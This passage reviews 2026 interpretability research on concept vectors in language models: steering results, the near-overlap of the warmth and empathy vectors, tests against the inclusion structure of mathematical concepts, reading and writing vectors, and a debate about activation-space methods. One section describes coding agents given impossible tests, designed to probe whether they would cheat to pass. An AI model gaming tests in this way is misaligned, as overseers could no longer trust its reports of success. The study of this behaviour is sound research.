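For the steering test, gpt-oss-120b wrote 24 neutral prompts on each pair's theme. It wrote no usable prompts for one pair, about child sexual abuse material, which left 1,035 pairs. The same model then rated the steered answers on AxBench's three criteria. At the best layer and strength, the average score out of 2 was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

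On AxBench, the difference in means scored only 0.16 to 0.32 in the settings described earlier. The task here is easier, so the higher scores don't show that stories produce vectors four times as good. Unlike AxBench's requests, these prompts already concern the right theme, so the vector only has to move the answer toward one concept in the pair. An unsteered answer may already lean that way. Steered answers did score higher than unsteered answers to the same prompts, which is better evidence that the vectors have an effect.

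The averages also don't show that some of the text was broken. At a strength of 0.5, 47% of Qwen's answers were highly repetitive when it was steered towards the second concept in a pair, compared with 17% for the first. For Gemma, the figures were 2% and 1%. The fluency rating penalises repetition, but the concept rating depends entirely on how the judge interprets abstract concepts such as "intellectual honesty about limits". Comparing a sample of the judge's ratings with human ratings would show how reliable they are.

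### Warmth, empathy and other neighbours

In Qwen, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the vector for empathy against indifference and 0.850 with the one for care against harm. The warmth vector's median similarity to the other concepts is 0.163. To test whether such close neighbours were just noisy copies of one direction, Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories for each concept in half. They compared each concept's distance to its nearest neighbour with the distance that sampling error alone would produce, measuring both as the sine of an angle. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the neighbour was more than 2.4 times the distance expected from sampling error.

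The warmth and empathy vectors differ, but a detector may still confuse the two concepts. A text that moves the activation purely along the warmth vector scores 94% as high for empathy as for warmth. Only 11% of the empathy vector's squared length is perpendicular to warmth. Changing which model writes the stories rotates a typical vector further than changing the concept from warmth to empathy does, so part of even this small difference could come from how the models write about each concept. Texts that are warm but not empathetic, and the reverse, would directly test whether the vectors distinguish the two.

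When concept vectors overlap, steering can also produce the wrong concept. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, made emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model that can process and produce speech at the same time. Vectors for anger from two separate groups of speakers had a similarity of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. When Kuli steered the model towards anger, an emotion classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. Steering towards sadness, whose vector was not close to that of any other emotion, worked well.

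Like Jeong, Kuli had subtracted neutral examples, so the vectors probably shared a component for emotion in general. Removing half of this component raised the probability of anger to 0.29, above that of happiness, but removing all of it lowered the probability of anger to 0.02. Both changes made the results for surprise worse. The shared component therefore seems to include part of what makes speech sound angry, so it isn't simply a confound.

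The story vectors also overlap heavily. After scaling each vector to length 1, six perpendicular directions account for 64% of the total squared length of all 1,036 vectors in Qwen. The largest accounts for 24% and runs roughly from sabotage and exploitation to trust and collaboration, so using opposites has not removed the contrast between good and bad, which many of the pairs contain by design. Because the vectors share these directions, dozens of scores that move together may reflect one change in the model.

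The pattern of similarities between concepts was nearly the same in all three models. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that one model can therefore be used in place of the others to answer broad questions about which concepts are close. But all three models have 8 to 9 billion parameters and were given the same stories, so this is little evidence about much larger models.

### Coding agents with impossible tests

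In one application, each model worked as a coding agent on two tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one task, a test required a program to add 100,000 numbers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In the other, a test contradicted the written specification. The agent could edit files, run the tests, submit its work or give up. Scherbakov and colleagues ran each task 32 times per model and computed all 1,036 scores at every turn.

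Some scores followed the cycle of editing and testing. In Qwen, "sycophancy" and "confirmation bias" rose when the agent ran the tests and fell when it next wrote code. Llama showed a similar pattern for "confirmation bias" and "shortcut acceptance". Other scores drifted over the whole attempt. The score for fear rose in all three models, and Llama's scores shifted away from planning and from breaking the problem into parts.

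A long record of error messages could raise the fear score by itself, even without growing distress over repeated failure. A solvable task with equally many turns would help to separate these explanations. The later averages also include only the attempts that lasted that long. The agent had no user to flatter, so the "sycophancy" score may reflect a difference between the text of testing and writing turns. Scherbakov and colleagues chose the layers and token positions that showed the clearest contrast between those turns, and they call the curves descriptive. The curves don't show whether any score predicts that an agent will cheat.

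A similar problem affects their study of Qwen's reasoning on maths and science questions. Uncertainty scores fell sharply near the end of correct solutions but stayed high in incorrect ones. However, 63 of the 127 incorrect attempts ended before the model finished reasoning or gave a final answer. The scores may have stayed high partly because these attempts had not reached a conclusion, rather than because the model had detected a mistake.

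## Mathematical concepts compared with exact definitions

The vectors for warmth and empathy nearly coincide, but it is hard to say whether they should, because nobody can state exactly how the two concepts are related. Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, so the relations between them are known. For example, every field is a ring and every ring is a group under addition, but not the other way round. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) uses these relations to test how much of a known structure concept vectors preserve.

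### 201 concepts and their definitions

Of the 201 concepts, 101 are structures, such as groups, metric spaces and trees. The rest are techniques like induction, constructions like the quotient ring, properties, theorems, and 18 particular objects such as the integers. Gangloff connected the structures in an inclusion graph. An arrow leads from one structure to another if every example of the first is also an example of the second, unless this already follows from other arrows. The ancestors of "field" are the structures one can reach from it by following the arrows. The distance between two structures is the number of steps between them, ignoring the arrows' direction.

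Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts that use each concept. It was instructed not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. For each concept, Gangloff averaged the activations at the last token of each text, then subtracted the average over all concepts. Most experiments used two Qwen-based reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some also used a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion.

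The scores depended heavily on which average was subtracted. In the 7-billion-parameter model, when Gangloff subtracted the average for generic mathematical text, texts about one structure scored 86% as high on an unrelated structure as texts about that unrelated structure did. Subtracting the average over all concepts reduced this to about zero, while the score on the parent, the next structure up in the graph, stayed at 76%.

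### A narrow range of steering strengths

Gangloff first tested the vectors by steering, measuring strength as a fraction of an activation's typical length. When the larger model continued a text about a concept, adding the vector of that concept's parent raised the parent's score only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55. In the smaller model, the range started at 0.36. Weaker steering had almost no effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. Emotion vectors changed Claude's behaviour at a strength of 0.05, but that was a different model and a different kind of measurement.

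Even within this range, steering changed the text little. In the smaller model, the parent concept's name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words in texts about the child concept without steering, and 0.73 times at a strength of 0.55. After prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the concept's name almost never appeared, with or without steering.

Another language model compared steered and unsteered texts and judged which was more about the concept. On the unrelated prompts, it found no difference in 95–98% of comparisons. To check whether the judge could detect a difference, Gangloff took unsteered texts and inserted one sentence that was about the concept but did not name it. The judge often detected this change, although it raised the concept score by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for steering. Steering can therefore raise a concept's score without producing text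 that a reader would connect with the concept, which makes the score a poor check on whether steering has worked.

The judge's verdict is less informative for texts about related structures, because even when sentences about the parent were inserted into these texts, the judge gave credit only if those sentences named the parent.

### Reading and writing vectors

A vector can detect a concept well but steer weakly towards it, as also happens on AxBench. Gangloff calls the ordinary concept vector the "reading vector" and compares it with a "writing vector", the direction that most raises the logit of the concept's name.

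To find the writing vector, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation at the steering layer, averaged over many texts. Let u be the direction in the final activation that raises the name's logit. Up to a constant factor, a small push δ changes the logit by about

u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

For a push δ of a given length, uᵀJδ is largest when δ points along w = Jᵀu, so w is the writing vector. A push of length α along the reading vector v moves the activation along w by only α times the cosine similarity of v and w.

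The table compares 48 emotions with two groups of mathematical concepts. Some of the mathematical concepts, like "ring", have names that are also everyday words. The rank is the median position of the concept's name when all tokens are sorted by how much the reading vector raises their log-probability. The range of ranks covers two steering strengths.

| | Emotions | Mathematics, everyday names | Other mathematics |
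|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, 7B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average cosine, 32B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rank of the name, 7B | 46–60 | 160–200 | 1,500–3,800 |
| Rank of the name, 32B | 20–40 | 1,900–3,700 | 16,000–29,000 |

Unrelated directions in these models typically have cosines of about ±0.015, so many of the mathematical vectors are hardly more aligned with their writing vectors than expected by chance. At a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, the reading vector must be 50 to 100 times as strong as the writing vector to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths. Emotion vectors are only slightly better aligned, at about 85 degrees from their writing vectors, and the factor for them is 11 to 18.

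Names with several tokens complicate the comparison, because Gangloff could compute a writing vector only for the first token, such as "metric" in "metric space". Only 15 of the 136 mathematical concepts in this test have single-token names, but the difference remained with those alone. In the larger model, choosing the closest of 12 concepts' writing vectors to a given reading vector identified the right concept 28% of the time for mathematics and 78% for emotions. Guessing would be right 8% of the time.

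The writing vector also seems to produce the word rather than the concept. Gangloff removed it while the smaller model was working through problems. The model then wrote the word 33 to 41 percentage points less often than when another concept's writing vector was removed, but it still expressed the idea in other words. A small cosine therefore explains why a vector doesn't produce a concept's name, but the vector could still produce the concept.

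In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between the difference in means and a steering direction was about as low for a behaviour they could steer as for one they could not. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the difference in means between questions about real and invented things separated the two perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. Its cosine with a direction that promotes refusals was −0.06. When they steered the format of the model's output, one direction removed unwanted formatting in every case, and the difference in means was nearly perpendicular to that direction too.

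### Closeness without inclusion

Since steering was such a weak test, Gangloff turned to the inclusion graph. For concepts c and c′, the following ratio measures how high texts about c score on the vector for c′, compared with texts about c′ itself:

r(c → c′) ≈ (v_c · v_c′) / |v_c′|²

The ratio is 1 if the texts about c score as high as those about c′, and 0 if they score like the average text. The exact version scores each text on a vector computed without that text. The table gives the average ratio at three distances in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

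| Distance in the graph | c′ is an ancestor of c | Neither includes the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The ratio falls with distance in both columns, so the vectors reflect how close two concepts are. Gangloff argues that they should also reflect inclusion, because a text about fields is also about rings. The averages for ancestors are higher, but single pairs vary so much that the ancestor had the higher ratio in only 55% of comparisons at equal distance (95% confidence interval 43% to 66%). The figure for the other three models was 50–52%. The confidence intervals for all four models include 50%, the rate expected by chance, but they are so wide that a modest effect can't be ruled out. The four results are also not independent, because all the models processed the same texts.

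It is debatable whether concept vectors should follow logical inclusion. Every square is a parallelogram, but a text about squares may never mention anything that matters for parallelograms in general. A vector could therefore represent the topic of a text very well without reflecting that inclusion.

Gangloff also tested whether r reflects the direction of inclusion. If texts about fields are about rings but not the reverse, r(field → ring) should be larger than r(ring → field). This held for 54–57% of pairs at the layer reported for all four models, which is again compatible with chance. The weak result may come from the formula. The dot product is the same in both orders, so if it is positive, the comparison depends only on which vector is shorter. The lengths could reflect inclusion. For example, if v_ring = (2,0) and v_field = (2,1), the dot product is 4, so r(field → ring) = 4/4 = 1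 and r(ring → field) = 4/5 = 0.8. But a vector's length also depends on how far the concept's texts are from the average text, and length seems an unlikely way for a model to represent the logic of definitions.

The vectors also don't combine the way definitions do. Requiring inverses turns a monoid into a group and a semiring into a ring, so by analogy with "King − Man + Woman", the vector for group − monoid should be similar to the one for ring − semiring. Over 21 pairs of structures, difference vectors for the same added requirement had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with about 0.01 for different requirements.

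### The same tests on word counts

The closeness might come from vocabulary, because texts about rings and fields share many words. To check, Gangloff built a second set of vectors without a neural network. Each text was represented by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, with more weight on those frequent in that text and less on those common in the others. A standard method then compressed each representation to 512 numbers, which made texts on the same subject similar even if they shared few words. The other steps were the same.

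These vectors separated each concept's texts from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.72–0.79 for the models' middle-layer vectors. Their ratios showed the same decline with distance and also failed to reflect inclusion. When Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that the word-based ratios could predict, the remainder no longer declined with distance.

The word-based vectors draw on the whole text, while the activations come only from its last token, which may be a full stop after a generic closing sentence. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' AUROC to 0.95–0.97. Among texts that the word-based vectors scored about equally, these averages still separated the concepts with an AUROC of 0.76–0.80, so they contain information beyond word counts. The inclusion tests are worth repeating with these averages, especially because Sofroniew and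 colleagues also averaged over tokens when they made emotion vectors.

Removing the similarity that words can predict may also remove evidence of understanding. A model that understood how rings and fields are related would represent them as close, but their shared vocabulary would also predict that closeness. Gangloff grants that the comparison cannot separate these two explanations. Still, the comparison shows that closeness between vectors, which other studies have found for emotions and safety concepts, is weak evidence of understanding until someone has run the same test on the words.

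Word counts did as well as concept vectors on the models' own reasoning. In 360 attempts at mathematics problems, the concept vectors detected which technique an attempt used with an AUROC of 0.74–0.80, compared with 0.78–0.80 for the vectors based on word counts. Both often worked even when the technique's name never appeared, since a proof by induction still contains phrases like "base case".

### What the models represent about membership

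The failure on inclusion could mean that the models don't represent it. Gangloff tested a closely related question, whether a particular object belongs to a structure. The hardest cases are near misses, such as S₃, the group of all rearrangements of three things, which isn't abelian because the result of two rearrangements can depend on their order.

Gangloff trained a linear probe on the last token of statements such as "ℤ is a field", holding out one structure at a time for testing. The probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. A probe on word counts scored 0.20. The models therefore represent membership in a way that carries over to new structures.

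This truth probe tests membership rather than the arrows of the graph, which statements like "every ring is a field" would test directly. The probe's statements also make an explicit claim for the model to evaluate, while the texts used to build the concept vectors may never address whether something is an abelian group.

The ordinary concept vectors predicted membership little better than chance, because they measure what a text is about, which can include properties its subject lacks. "ℤ is not a field" scored about the same as "ℤ is a field". Texts about S₃ scored higher for "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which form an abelian group. S₃ is the textbook example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it discuss commutativity at length.

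Gangloff then computed directions in two new ways. The statement direction is the average activation for true statements "x is a c" minus the average for false ones. The question direction uses activations at the last token of the object's name in questions like "Is ℤ a field?". It is the average for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for those that don't. The table gives AUROCs for telling members from non-members in the larger model, with the tested object left out when computing the two new directions.

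| Tested on | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

Gangloff concludes that the failure comes from the choice of texts, token and contrast class, since all three directions are differences in means. The improvement is clear, but it may not reflect the definitions. In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activation at "ℤ" is the same whether the question goes on to ask about fields or groups. The question direction is therefore just the difference between the mean activations for two lists of objects. If most of the fields on the list are number systems, it may detect number systems. The texts about objects include six direct comparisons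 between an object that belongs to the structure and one that belongs only to its parent. Neither new direction got more than two of these right, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Features of the activations or of the model

*Concept vectors* that word counts can match are an example of a more general worry. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an Alignment Forum post from the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. The post argues that a method that looks at one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

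In the simplest example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The model treats x and y as independent and never uses the curve, but anyone who studies the model's activations will find it. Real text is full of such patterns, and the vocabulary that rings and fields share could be one.

Another example shows the reverse problem, in which the activations don't reveal what the model uses. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the weighted sum

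w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀a₁₀ ≈ x²

Only one direction in this ten-dimensional space affects what the model computes next. The next layer's weights determine which direction that is, so it can't be identified from the activations alone.

The post is mainly about methods that split activations into parts without using labels, such as sparse autoencoders. A difference in means has the advantage that a person chose the concept, but like those methods, it doesn't account for what later layers do with the activation. The writing vector does, because J contains the derivatives of everything that follows.

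Several commenters accepted the examples but not the claim in the title. One pointed out that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Another suggested changing a feature during a run and checking whether the output changes as expected. A third argued that it is already useful to know that a model represents red squares, even if it uses "red" and "square" separately. A reply defending the post objected that the same defence would apply to the raw neurons, which also contain all the information in some form. The reply included a concession that the post has no conclusive argument, which is why its title only says "may be".

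Another comment was that even someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Concept vectors at least start from a human concept.

Later experiments provide some evidence that models respond differently to these vectors than to random directions. *Finding features in transformers* rotated activations at an early layer towards various directions and measured the change near the end of the model. Differences in means, for example between English and Mandarin, had an effect at much smaller angles than random directions did. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended this to six models by comparing single directions with mixtures of two. A mixture works as well as either direction alone if the model responds only to the overall size of a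 push, but it needs a larger push if the model is tuned to particular directions. They describe this with an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and higher in the second. It was about 2.3 for differences in means and about 2 for random directions.

The difference is smaller than it may sound. For an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions that are equally effective alone, their formula implies that the push must be larger by a factor of

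2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is only about 1.05 for p = 2.3. The concepts were also ones like language, gender and sentiment, which affect almost every word that follows. Running the same test on Gangloff's vectors would show whether the models are similarly tuned to "abelian group".

The post proposed studying the weights as well. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a language model's weight matrices into simple parts. Each input needs only a few of these parts, and the others can be removed in any combination. This let them edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But the model has 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest model Gangloff studied. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) objects that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that activations are needed to tell which parts the model uses.

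### How far the results carry

The results on closeness and inclusion come from four models, three of them from the Qwen family, and those on steering and membership come from only two. Gangloff repeated the inclusion test with paragraphs from Wikipedia and got the same result, so the use of generated texts probably doesn't explain it. Several other failures are based on very few cases, such as 12 pairs for steering a child towards its parent and six for the direct comparisons of objects. The vectors are also fairly noisy. Two vectors for the same concept, each computed from half of the texts, had a cosine of about 0.70. If their errors are unrelated, each has a cosine of about √0.70 = 0.84 with the vector that unlimited texts would give. Noise could therefore reduce a cosine of 0.10 with the writing vector to 0.08, but not to 0.02.

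The two model sizes tested provide no evidence that larger models have vectors that follow the definitions better. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the membership probe improved from 0.85 to 0.98, while the result on the ancestor test fell from 55% to 50%. The larger model evidently knew more mathematics, but the standard method for constructing the vectors captured none of the difference.
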